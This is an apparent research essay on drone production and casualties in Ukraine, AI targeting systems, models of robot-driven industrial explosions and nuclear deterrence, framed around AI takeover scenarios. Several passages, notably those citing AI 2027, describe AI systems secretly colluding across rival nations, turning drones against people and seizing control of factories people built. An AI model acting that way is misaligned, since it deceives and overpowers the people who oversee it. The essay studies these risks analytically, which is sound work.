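Ukraine made 800,000 drones of all kinds in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least four million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The seven million in the title is the government's plan for this year. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn expected five to six million in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*. In July, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, put output at ten million a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces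 10 Million Drones a Year*). These figures may differ partly because actual output is being confused with what factories could build with enough funding. Horowitz and colleagues think a shortage of money leaves $25–40 billion of Ukraine's arms-making capacity underused.

Most figures on Russia's drone production come from its opponents. In May, Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's top commander, said that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns*. The Ukrainian General Staff described a similar plan as three million more than in 2025, which implies about four million that year (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*, 2026). Russia's statistics office publishes growth rates, and Ukrainian News, citing Bloomberg, reports that drone production in April 2026 was 117% higher than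 a year earlier, which is consistent with the Ukrainian claims.

| Year | Ukraine's drone output | Russia's drone output | Territory Russia gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 (FPV only) | No figure | More than 60,000 km² in the first months |
| 2023 | 800,000 | No figure | Less than 5,600 km² in 2023 and 2024 together |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | No figure | See 2023 |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | About 4 million (FPV only, implied by a Ukrainian estimate) | More than 5,600 km² |
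| 2026 | 5–10 million, depending on the source | 7.3 million planned (FPV only, Ukrainian estimate) | About 1,700 km² (Ukraine) or 6,500 km² (Russia) |

Russia made its largest gains before either side had many drones. In 2025 it gained about 0.94% of Ukraine, according to an AFP count that includes some areas only Moscow claims (The Moscow Times, 2026). Ukraine's army chief put Russia's gains in 2026 at about 1,700 km², or roughly 0.3% of the country (Vivdych, 2026). Russia claimed 6,500 km², which would be about 1.1%.

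The Russian claim is hard to believe. *Rússia reivindica captura de 5.300 km2 de território ucraniano em 2026* (Jornal Económico, 2026) reports that in mid-September Russia's defence ministry put its gains for the year at 5,300 km², so it has since claimed about 1,200 km² more. But *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that maps the front, found a net Russian loss of territory in both September and October. For November, ISW found a net Russian gain of less than 20 km².

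Independent counts also disagree. For November, ISW found a small Russian gain, but Костенко (2026) reports a net Russian loss in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* ("Ukraine's armed forces won back 88 km² in November"). The front has become so porous that mapmakers must often decide whether a few hidden soldiers amount to control of a village. Russia and Ukraine planned to build more than 12 million drones between them this year, but even by Russia's own figures they have fought over about 1% of Ukraine.

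### How many casualties drones cause

The Ukrainian General Staff estimates that 46,230 Russian soldiers were killed or severely wounded in September 2026, about 70% of them (32,739) by drones. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) takes its total from Ukraine's defence ministry, which counted up to late October. Horowitz and colleagues attribute 75–85% of casualties in the zone around the front line to drones. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) quotes a higher figure from a former Ukrainian defence minister, but it is a share of strikes rather than casualties, and many of those strikes hit vehicles and buildings.

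Ukraine has unusually good records for a country at war. The defence ministry says that units record every drone casualty on video and that a government agency checks the footage. Units earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for more drones and equipment, which gives them a reason to film everything but also to exaggerate. Because drones film their own attacks and artillery shells don't, the records could also overstate drones' share of casualties. But even if other weapons caused a third of the casualties attributed to drones in September, drones would still account for 47% of the total.

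Nobody publishes equally detailed figures for Ukrainian losses. Rushton writes that drones cause the vast majority of casualties on both sides.

These losses are a large part of why the front moves so little. A Ukrainian military spokesman quoted by Rushton says that the zone where drones can hit almost anything that moves now reaches 20 km, and that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that drones seemed to be making the front more static. Troops can't gather for an attack without being seen from above, so the defenders know where the attack will come.

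Russia has responded by sending in soldiers a few at a time, hoping that some get through. This has become less effective as Ukraine has got better at finding them, according to a Ukrainian analyst in Dominican Republic Post's *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report. If both numbers in the title are right, Russia lost about 3,400 soldiers for each square kilometre it gained. The casualty figure is a Ukrainian estimate that Al Jazeera could not verify.

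### Which parts of a strike are automatic

Surveillance drones and satellites produce far more video than people can watch, so militaries use software to flag what looks like a vehicle or a gun position. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, writes that Ukraine also uses hacked security cameras and mobile phones, and identifies targets almost in real time. An officer or a drone crew normally decides which targets to attack.

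The drone then has to find its way. Both armies jam satellite navigation, so some drones work out their position by comparing the ground below with stored images. Armies also use simpler solutions than AI, such as a long fibre-optic cable trailed behind the drone, which gives the pilot a link that jammers cannot break.

Software can help a drone recognise a target when it gets close. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can identify 64 categories of military equipment. But a program that can distinguish a tank from a lorry may be unable to determine whether the crew has abandoned the tank or is trying to surrender.

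Automation matters most in the last stretch of a drone's flight. A drone often loses its radio link just before impact, because it has dropped too low for the signal or the target carries a jammer. Without a pilot's control, it would probably miss. With a module such as Ukraine's TFL-1, a person chooses the target beforehand and the drone can continue to it by itself if the link fails. This would not count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because a human selected the target.

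Some weapons do meet that definition. Vision of Humanity reports that Russia has fielded V2U drones, which carry a commercial Nvidia chip and identify targets without an operator. It does not say how many there are or how often they choose the right target, so its report does not show whether full autonomy works in battle or is still mostly an experiment.

People still do most of the other work, including assembling the drones, driving them to the front, attaching the explosives and deciding where to send them. Scharre writes that in late 2025 the tens of thousands of drones at the front were mostly remotely controlled and did not cooperate with one another. Ferguson, writing eight months later, describes "drone walls" that coordinate thousands of increasingly AI-controlled machines. Both accounts could be right, since a network can share warnings and assign drones to targets while pilots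 still fly many of the attacks.

Jamming keeps pushing both armies towards more autonomy. A drone that loses contact with its pilot must either abandon its mission or continue on its own, and a commander who is short of weapons will want it to continue. The need to act quickly adds to this pressure. Scharre cites a question from Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, about what America would do if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

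### AI target selection in the Middle East

Israel and the United States have used AI mainly to produce targets for aircraft and missiles. The need to find targets used to limit how long an air campaign could last. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, said that analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and an AI system produced 100 a day during the fighting of 2021.

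After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel used two automated targeting systems in Gaza. The Gospel recommended buildings as targets, while Lavender rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group and flagged about 37,000 of them. According to Vision of Humanity, analysts reportedly spent only 20 seconds on each recommendation before authorising a strike. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

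Israeli intelligence officers who described Lavender to journalists in 2024 said it was wrong in about 10% of cases. If so, it flagged some 3,700 people by mistake. The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that the systems were only tools for analysts, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the military's records. But if analysts spent anywhere near as little as 20 seconds on each target, they had formal control over the strikes but very little effective control. Researchers who study AI advice to nuclear leaders worry about the same gap.

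American forces used the Maven Smart System, which analyses satellite images to identify targets, in their 2026 war with Iran. Vision of Humanity reports that US Central Command carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, an average of one every 48 seconds, after cutting a process from hours or days to seconds. Planners can prepare target lists for months before a war, so the number of strikes does not show how many targets the software found that day, or how well anyone checked them.

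Speed did not bring a decisive victory in either place. An army can run out of useful targets long before its opponent gives up. Hamas still controlled part of Gaza when a ceasefire began in October 2025, after two years of bombing and ground fighting. Ferguson thinks the United States "ultimately lost a war it should have won" against Iran. That verdict is contentious, and he blames the shortage of American drones more than any failing in AI.

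### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used 117 small drones to attack bomber bases deep inside Russia. It launched them from lorries already in the country. Zelensky said the operation had taken more than a year and a half to prepare.

Ukrainian agents smuggled the drones into Russia and hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins. They loaded the cabins onto lorries and hired drivers, who apparently knew nothing about the cargo, to take them near the bases. The SBU then opened the roofs by remote control and the drones took off. They had only a few kilometres to fly, so defences designed to detect aircraft and missiles arriving from abroad had little chance of stopping them.

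People planned the operation and did most of the flying, with AI as a backup. Each drone had its own pilot, who controlled it from far away through Russian mobile phone networks. The SBU later said that some drones lost their signal and that AI then guided them along a planned route. Ukrainian developers had reportedly trained the software on old Soviet bombers in a museum to recognise the weakest parts of each aircraft.

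The SBU aimed at five bases. Satellite images later showed wrecked aircraft at two of them: Belaya, in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine, and Olenya, in the Arctic. An attack in the far east failed when the lorry apparently caught fire on the way. Most of the wrecked aircraft were Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which Russia had been using to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. Both types can also carry nuclear weapons, and Russia has not built either since the early 1990s.

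Estimates of the damage differ by a factor of about four. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, or 34% of Russia's cruise-missile carriers, and done $7 billion of damage. American officials told Reuters the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed around ten. A NATO official estimated that 10 to 13 were destroyed and more than 40 damaged. A German general who coordinated military aid to Ukraine estimated that the drones had damaged about 10% of the strategic bomber fleet. Russia's deputy foreign minister said the aircraft were damaged but not destroyed and that Russia would repair them.

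Much of the disagreement is about whether to count aircraft hit or aircraft destroyed. The SBU's numbers imply a fleet of about 120 aircraft (41 ÷ 0.34), so 10 to 13 destroyed would be 8–11% of the fleet. The number hit can be much larger than the number destroyed, because an aircraft with a hole in its wing may fly again. The satellite images disprove the Russian claim that the attack destroyed nothing.

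Even on the low estimates, the damage was worth far more than the drones. At $5,000 each, which is probably too high, the drones would have cost less than $600,000 in total. That figure excludes the lorries, agents and 18 months of planning that the operation needed. The operation also depended on surprise. Russia has since moved bombers to more distant bases, and guards now have reason to search parked lorries.

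Russia kept most of its bombers and its missiles in silos and submarines. How far conventional attacks could disable an arsenal is a separate question about deterrence. The preparation may be the more worrying precedent for what an AI system could do if it wanted to hurt a nuclear-armed state. A small organisation moved weapons across a hostile country for months, with help from people who didn't know what they were carrying.

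### Would better machines break the stalemate?

Drones can now inflict most of the losses in a major war, and Ukraine's Spider's Web operation used them to hit targets thousands of kilometres from the front. But where both sides have many drones, as in Ukraine, each army destroys the other's soldiers and equipment without being able to advance.

Part of the reason is that flying drones cannot hold ground. An FPV drone stays in the air for minutes, but somebody has to occupy a trench for weeks. Ukraine has started to close this gap with ground robots. In July 2025 one of its brigades said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and robots, and the General Staff says robots are replacing some personnel. But these machines mostly carry supplies, clear mines and evacuate the wounded, and they need people to load, repair and usually steer them.

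Drones also depend on human industry. Ukrainian companies build them in many scattered workshops, which Russian missiles have failed to shut down. People do the work there, and AI-powered robots still fail at nine in ten everyday tasks, according to Stanford researchers cited by Vision of Humanity. About 38% of the components in Ukrainian drones in 2025 were Chinese, according to Horowitz and colleagues, and China makes at least 90% of the permanent magnets that drone motors need. An AI system that turned on people with today's drones would have a formidable army until its stocks ran out.

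A believer in the takeover scenarios can reply that all of this describes present machines and two sides of roughly equal strength. The first point is a good one. Scharre argues that the dramatic change would come from coordination, not from the aircraft. Ten thousand drones that attack from several directions at once and adjust to what the enemy does are far more dangerous than ten thousand that hunt separately, and no human staff could direct them all. Better software could make this coordination possible without any new hardware. Scharre expected the shift to take several decades, but he said so in October 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since then.

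Drones also have physical limits that software alone won't remove. Their batteries run down, and small drones carry little explosive. Whether robots can take over the supply lines and factories, and how quickly they could then multiply, depends more on industrial growth than on anything that has happened at the front.

There is also some evidence that drones bring quick victories when only one side is ready for them. In 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour and ageing air defences in Nagorno-Karabakh, and won the war in 44 days. Ukraine had almost no navy, but Scharre estimates that it spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and sank or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions, which largely neutralised the Russian fleet in the Black Sea. But Azerbaijani infantry still had to climb to the town of Shusha and take it,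 and Ukraine's success at sea did not end the war on land.

Ferguson blames the stalemate in Ukraine on Russian incompetence and the American failure in Iran on obsolete forces. He thinks a modern American military using tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day could have destroyed most of Iran's military assets. This is a forecast, because nobody has fought such a war. It assumes that Iran would not have adapted, although Ukraine and Russia have changed their equipment and tactics every few weeks to cope with each other's drones. Russian incompetence also can't fully explain the stalemate, because Ukraine, which Ferguson considers the most sophisticated drone power in the world, has not broken through.

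The assumption of equal sides could also fail if the two sides' machines cooperated. Attrition in Ukraine depends on each side's machines fighting the other's. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems secretly cooperate, so neither country's drones would protect it from the other's. Armies that bought their targeting software from the same few companies, or from companies whose models shared a hidden flaw, might face a milder version of this problem. Nothing like it has happened in any war so far, and commanders of equally matched drone forces would have no warning of it until the drones stopped fighting each other.

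## Models of how fast automated factories could build military power

Russia and Ukraine both need people to build, carry and launch their drones. If robots did that work for only one side, that side could keep expanding its army, even with weapons no better than today's, until the other could not resist it. Researchers who have tried to calculate how fast this could happen call it an industrial explosion, in which industrial growth speeds up rapidly and keeps speeding up once machines can build more machines without human labour.

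### How factories could multiply

A company that doubles its factories today needs twice as many workers, so there is little point in building factories much faster than the workforce grows. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that about four-fifths of output goes to consumption and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

If robots could do the work, factories could make their own workers. A group of factories could build and staff a second group, and the two together could build two more. The time it takes the stock of robots or factories to double, called the doubling time, would stay the same as long as the owners reinvested the same share of output and materials did not run short. Ten doublings multiply the stock by about a thousand. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, but automating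 research without production might not be.

A government building up its military with automated factories can leave weapons production until last. Suppose a set of factories can either copy itself in a year or spend the year making one unit of weapons. A government that makes only weapons has five units after five years. If it splits its capacity evenly each year, it has about 6.6. If it only copies factories for four years, it has 16 times its original capacity and can make 16 units in the fifth year. During the first four years, an observer would see only factories.

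Over a long enough period, a planner who wants more of almost any product does best to build up whatever mix of industries grows fastest, and to switch to making that product only near the end. Economists have known a general version of this since the 1950s as the turnpike theorem, named after the driver who detours to reach a fast road. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, from a series of posts that sets out Binder's calculations, applies the theorem to automated industry.

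Real factories take time to convert. Ford needed eight to ten months to change one plant in Kentucky from petrol to electric vehicles, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. A government that waited too long to convert its factories would have enormous factories but a small army, and would be vulnerable if a rival guessed what the factories were for.

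### Where the one-year doubling time comes from

In *AI 2027*, AI-run economic zones are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The zones would double in about a year if they were cut off from the human economy, but trade with it lets them double faster. The scenario assumes that superintelligent systems direct every detail, investors provide trillions of dollars, governments waive most regulations, and most new capacity goes into building more capacity. It models the first stage on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks.

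The scenario's main evidence for the doubling time is that the cars a factory produces in under a year weigh about as much as the factory itself. The comparison is loose because a car factory depends on steelworks, mines and power stations that it does not reproduce. The scenario also cites insects and plants, which can double in weeks. These examples show that physics allows fast copying, but they are little help in predicting when engineers could match it.

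For a fuller treatment, the scenario refers readers to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a report by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought. The report starts from construction times of one to three years for power plants and advanced factories. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them were doing so at any time, their number would grow by a factor of 1.75 every two years and double about every two and a half.

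They also calculate how fast robots could pay for themselves. A robot running almost around the clock works about five times as many hours as an employee, so it could earn $250,000 a year in a job that pays $50,000. If it costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it pays for itself in less than six months. Returns that high would attract heavy investment, but suppliers might not be able to deliver robots fast enough to meet the demand, and each robot would earn less as robots became common.

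Binder's estimate has the best data behind it. It uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the equipment each industry owns. Binder modeled an economy in which robots and computers replace every worker. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. Each industry's output has to cover the materials that all the others use, the replacement of worn-out equipment, and new equipment for growth. With only one industry, if machines produce 60% of their own value each year after covering materials and replacements, the stock of machines can grow by at most 60% a year.

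If factories ran as intensively as they do today, the whole economy could grow at a continuously compounded rate of at most about 0.56 a year, doubling every 15 months (ln 2 ÷ 0.56 = 1.24 years). At emergency wartime intensity, the maximum rate would be 0.79, and the economy would double in ten to eleven months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* reports that even if robots and computing each cost ten times as much as expected, the economy would still double in just over two years at today's intensity. If owners reinvested only half the output, Binder puts the doubling time at 20 months.

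These figures assume 2017 production methods. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets the methods adapt to robot labour and estimates four to eight months. But the calculation assumes that machines can do every job in a mine, a foundry or a building site, which no robot can yet do.

It also applies to an economy that has already been reorganized for growth. The actual US economy produces a lot of health care and housing and relatively few machine tools. Starting from that mix, with half of output reinvested and six-month construction delays, energy production would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Energy production is a reasonable proxy for the whole economy because every industry uses energy, and energy is the slowest important industry to expand.

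### Two sides that start equal

Suppose two countries begin with the same industrial capacity. One grows at 3% a year, as a healthy modern economy might, and has 1.16 times its original capacity after five years. The other doubles its capacity every year and has 32 times its original capacity after five years, about 28 times as much as the first country. If its capacity doubles every three years instead, it has only 3.2 times its original capacity after five years, about 2.7 times as much as the first country.

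| Growth of the faster side | Its capacity after five years | Ratio to a rival growing 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 32 times the start | 28 to 1 |
| Doubles every two years | 5.7 times | 4.9 to 1 |
| Doubles every three years | 3.2 times | 2.7 to 1 |
| Starts from today's American economy, with half of output reinvested and six-month delays | About 2.5 times | About 2.1 to 1 |

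The last row uses the energy figures from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* and is the most realistic of the four for the first five years after full automation. The 28 to 1 ratio applies only to an economy that has already made the change.

All four rows compare factories. The same ratios would apply to armies only if both countries spent the same share of output on weapons and neither started with a large stock of them. A country that feels threatened can raise that share a lot. According to Denain and Rivière, American fighter production grew by a factor of 2.8 a year during the Second World War, with human workers. If the slower country gave weapons ten times the share of output that its rival did, a 28 to 1 advantage in factories would become a 2.8 to 1 advantage in new weapons. The slower country would have to make this shift before its rival converted its own factories.

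The example also needs a reason why only one side has the fast-growing economy. If both economies doubled every year, the ratio between them would not change. Binder points out that a side with a two-year head start would then have four times the other's production.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a case in which the gap between two economies widens even though both have the same technology. If a bigger economy can make more robots and do more research, it may have a higher growth rate. Forethought models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size and k sets the speed. With k at 0.1, an economy of size 2 reaches 10 after four years, while an economy of size 1 reaches only 1.7, so a two-to-one lead becomes six to one.

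Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading among themselves. To outgrow the rest, the leading country would need more than half of world output, alone or with allies. It would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which Forethought considers the most serious obstacle. Companies would want to sell their robots abroad, and buyers could take them apart to learn how they work. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself.

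### What greater numbers are worth in battle

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple theory of numbers in combat around the start of the First World War. Suppose two forces, A and B, can all see and shoot at each other. Each side then loses soldiers or machines at a rate proportional to the number of enemies firing:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Here a and b are the quality of each side, measured as the number of enemies one of its members destroys per unit of time. It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight, so a side's fighting strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. This is why it is called the square law.

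If both sides' machines are equally good, a force of three has nine times the strength of a force of one, because it has three times as many shooters and the enemy's fire is spread over three times as many targets. When it has destroyed the smaller force, it has √(9 − 1) = 2.83 of its original three left, or about 94%. The smaller side would need machines nine times as good to draw.

Under this law, slow growth could be nearly as decisive as fast growth. With the 2.7 to 1 ratio from a three-year doubling time, the winner would keep 93% of its force, and even at 2 to 1 it would keep 87%. A country could therefore win a single open battle with few losses without the extreme figures in *AI 2027*.

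But the law often fails. If a narrow pass or street lets only a few machines fight at a time, the rest wait and losses are closer to one for one. Losses are also closer to one for one when forces fire blindly into an area, because a larger force gives the enemy more to hit. A defender who hides well can shoot at attackers who cannot shoot back. The law has fit casualty records from Kursk and the Ardennes in the Second World War poorly, partly because real forces receive reinforcements, run out of fuel and retreat.

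Small attack drones don't fit Lanchester's law either, because most of them destroy themselves when they hit. If each drone can destroy at most one enemy drone, a force of three that meets a force of one wins with two left, or 67%. Reusable robots with guns would be closer to Lanchester's assumptions. Even for them, the law describes how one force destroys another, not how it occupies a country, and Ukraine's drones have so far been little use for occupation.

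### How many robots the world makes now

Denain and Rivière estimate production in 2025 and how fast it had been growing since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

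How ambitious a target of a million robots a month is depends on the type of robot. The world already makes more than a million drones a month, but drones cannot build factories. A million humanoids a month would be 750 times the 2025 rate. The six-month doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide to future growth, because most buyers want them for research or publicity and few of the machines do useful work.

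Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual jobs at the end of 2027. They assume ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion. They think producing 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5–10 million is plausible. *AI 2027* projects production of 12 million robots a year, of various kinds, two years earlier. If most of those were humanoids, superintelligent management would have to account for the whole difference.

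### What could slow the factories

The tightest limit on humanoid production today is the supply of precision reducers, gearboxes that turn the fast, weak spin of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Each humanoid needs six reducers of one important type, and the world makes about three million of those a year, so output cannot pass 500,000 humanoids a year without new suppliers. Denain and Rivière think a rush of demand could raise reducer production 10–30 times by 2030, since making reducers does not require the extreme precision of chipmaking.

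New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Building and running them would require people at first, but not very many. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 staff, not counting the people who make the parts.

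Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so ore could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Oil is scarcer, and an economy that grew fourfold would use up most of what is left. Switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

Chips are harder to judge. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* objected that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be impossible with current technology, regardless of funding. The reply was that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs and that extra spending could compensate for long delays, but that the tables might not show the problem because they group chips into a larger industry. Chips' small share of the cost is weak evidence that they wouldn't limit growth, because a shortage of even a cheap part can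 stop a production line if nobody else makes it.

Permits can delay almost any large project. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country that waived them could soon have most of the world's industry, so others would feel pressure to do the same. Governments in an arms race might plausibly respond to that pressure, but a town council whose residents would live next to the plant is less likely to. American voters have recently rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot on them.

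Human labour may be the most fundamental limit. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that many tasks that are easy for people, such as handling awkward objects, are hard for machines. It defines a bottleneck task as one without which output cannot keep growing forever, unless each extra unit of that task becomes ever more valuable. If even one essential physical task cannot be automated at any price, production will still need people, however much computing power exists.

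Binder answers that people freed from automated tasks could do the remaining ones. If humans had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The arithmetic seems right, though a former accountant may not make a good pipe-fitter. An army also does not need unlimited growth, since a 20-fold increase would be enough to overwhelm most opponents. But people could stop the factories by refusing to do the remaining task.

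### An earlier estimate of drone swarms

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke examined whether autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years. They concluded that drone swarms were unlikely to cause one in the near term, mainly because nobody could make enough of them and states already had cheaper ways to kill on that scale.

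Their production figures came from before the war. Forecasters in 2019 expected armed forces worldwide to buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Consumers bought about five million drones in 2020, and forecasters expected them to buy 9.6 million in 2030. They also discussed an estimate that small killer drones might sell for $100 each. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the price, an attack that caused 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million, which was comparable to the cost of a single nuclear missile that could do more damage.

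The production argument looks weaker now. The world made 16 million drones in 2025, and Ukraine alone made 2,000 every four or five hours. Most of these were far smaller and cheaper than the attack drones in the 2019 forecast, but small, cheap drones are the kind a swarm would use. Maas and colleagues did allow that determined states might expand production if they came to see swarms as decisive in a war between equals.

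The cost argument has held up better. Ukraine's first-person-view drones cost $300–400, not $100, which would raise the price of the same attack to $120–160 million. Drones also miss far more than half the time. If Ukraine's claims about output and Russian losses in 2026 are roughly right, it has used between 14 and 28 drones for each Russian soldier killed or wounded, although many of those drones were scouting or attacking vehicles. At that ratio, a million casualties would take 14–28 million drones, or one to two years of world production at the 2025 rate, though unprotected civilians would be easier to hit than soldiers.

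Limited factory output is therefore no longer the main reason to doubt that drones could kill a million people. An attacker would still need a motive and a way to get millions of short-range drones within reach of their targets in several regions.

### Who could notice a build-up, and when

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a huge drone arsenal might be built in secret. They calculate that one beetle-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. But manufacturing the drones would be much harder to hide than storing them. Ten billion drones would be more than 600 times the number the world made in 2025, and the factories, power lines and shipments of parts would be hard to conceal. Maas and colleagues also doubt that drones so small could carry enough power and explosive to do more than spy.

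An industrial explosion would be even more visible. Satellites can photograph building sites, utilities know who is buying electricity, and makers of machine tools know their customers. But observers could not easily tell whether the factories were for weapons, because the factories would not make any until the late switch. Observers might also welcome the early boom if, as Binder expects, it draws more people into factory work.

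A robot economy that doubles at a steady rate takes little time to go from looking important to dominating. If a robot sector doubles every year until it equals the rest of the economy, it was one-eighth of that size three years earlier and about 3% of that size five years earlier. Governments have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than ten years, which is enough time for ten doublings at that rate.

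A smaller initial investment would leave more time to notice a buildup, but for most of that time the project might look like one more large company. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* includes a simple model in which investors divert a fraction s of national output into a self-reproducing sector that grows at rate g. If c is the amount of capital needed per unit of yearly output, total output doubles after (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/s) years. Diverting 13% of output, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, gives roughly five years. Diverting 0.1%, roughly a hundred times less, gives about twelve years, only a little more than twice as long.

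The best time to intervene is while the robots still depend on outsiders. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) measures this dependence by comparing the number of robots made with other robots' help to the number made by human-run industry. As long as the first number is much smaller, the robot population exists only because people keep manufacturing it, and an embargo on gear reducers or chips could stop its growth. Once robots run most of the supply chain, an embargo would do much less. A country could pass that point with far fewer robots than people, so counting robots would be a poor way to detect it.

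The government of the country where the factories stand has the most power to stop them, since it can refuse permits or cut off electricity, but it also has the most to gain from letting them grow. Binder thinks a worldwide ban would be very hard to sustain, because any state that broke it would become vastly richer within a few years. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that even a small country with a large enough head start could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. Forethought's analysis does not consider military intervention.

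The growth models compare one country with another and assume that owners control their machines. A takeover would set AI systems against people, and the systems would start with only what people had given them to manage. They would not have to outproduce anyone if they already controlled the factories and robots that people had paid for. This is why *AI 2027* places the last real chance to stop the takeover before the robot zones exist, when officials could still have refused to let AI run them.

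Foreign governments would not have that choice. A rival that saw the factories multiplying and could not stop them through trade would know its position would worsen every year. That would give it a reason to attack early, while the ratio was still closer to two to one than to 28 to one.

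## Whether nuclear weapons in human hands would stop a conventionally superior AI

A country losing an industrial race against AI-run factories would not have to match them if it had nuclear weapons. It could threaten to destroy whoever tried to conquer it, and the threat would not depend on how many robots the conqueror had. If this threat works, keeping launch authority in human hands limits what an AI could win by conventional force, as well as preventing an accidental war. In that case, most published takeover scenarios have overlooked their biggest obstacle.

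### How a second strike deters

An attacker that could win any conventional war could still lose its own cities if some of the defender's nuclear weapons survived and the defender's leaders could still order their use. To deter such an attacker, the defender needs weapons that the attacker can't find or can't destroy in time, and the attacker has to believe the defender would use them. The defender can meet both conditions without an army strong enough to hold the border.

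In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the different ways nuclear states protect their weapons. The United States divides its weapons among silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain has only submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on large lorries, which they move around and hide. The United States does not, because Americans would not accept nuclear weapons on their roads.

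Winter-Levy argues that resolve matters more than strength between nuclear states. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over anything Russian leaders consider vital, because they can always raise the risk of nuclear war. An AI-run economy with 28 times as many factories as its nuclear-armed rival might have just as little leverage over that rival's vital interests.

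Nuclear weapons protect only a country's vital interests. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. The stakes for Americans were too low for a nuclear threat to be believable.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, Thomas Schelling distinguishes deterrence from what he calls "compellence". Deterrence aims to stop an opponent from starting something. The threatening side sets a trip-wire and waits, so the opponent has to make the move that triggers it. Compellence aims to make an opponent act, for instance by withdrawing. The threatening side must then move first, set a deadline, and convince the opponent that the punishment will stop if it obeys. Nuclear weapons are therefore better at protecting what a country still holds than at recovering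 what it has given away.

### An AI-led state against another nuclear state

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that a country might reach if its army and industry ran on far better AI than anyone else's. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it overpower rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a rival's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would end deterrence, for example by letting the country find every submarine and mobile launcher, or intercept every missile.

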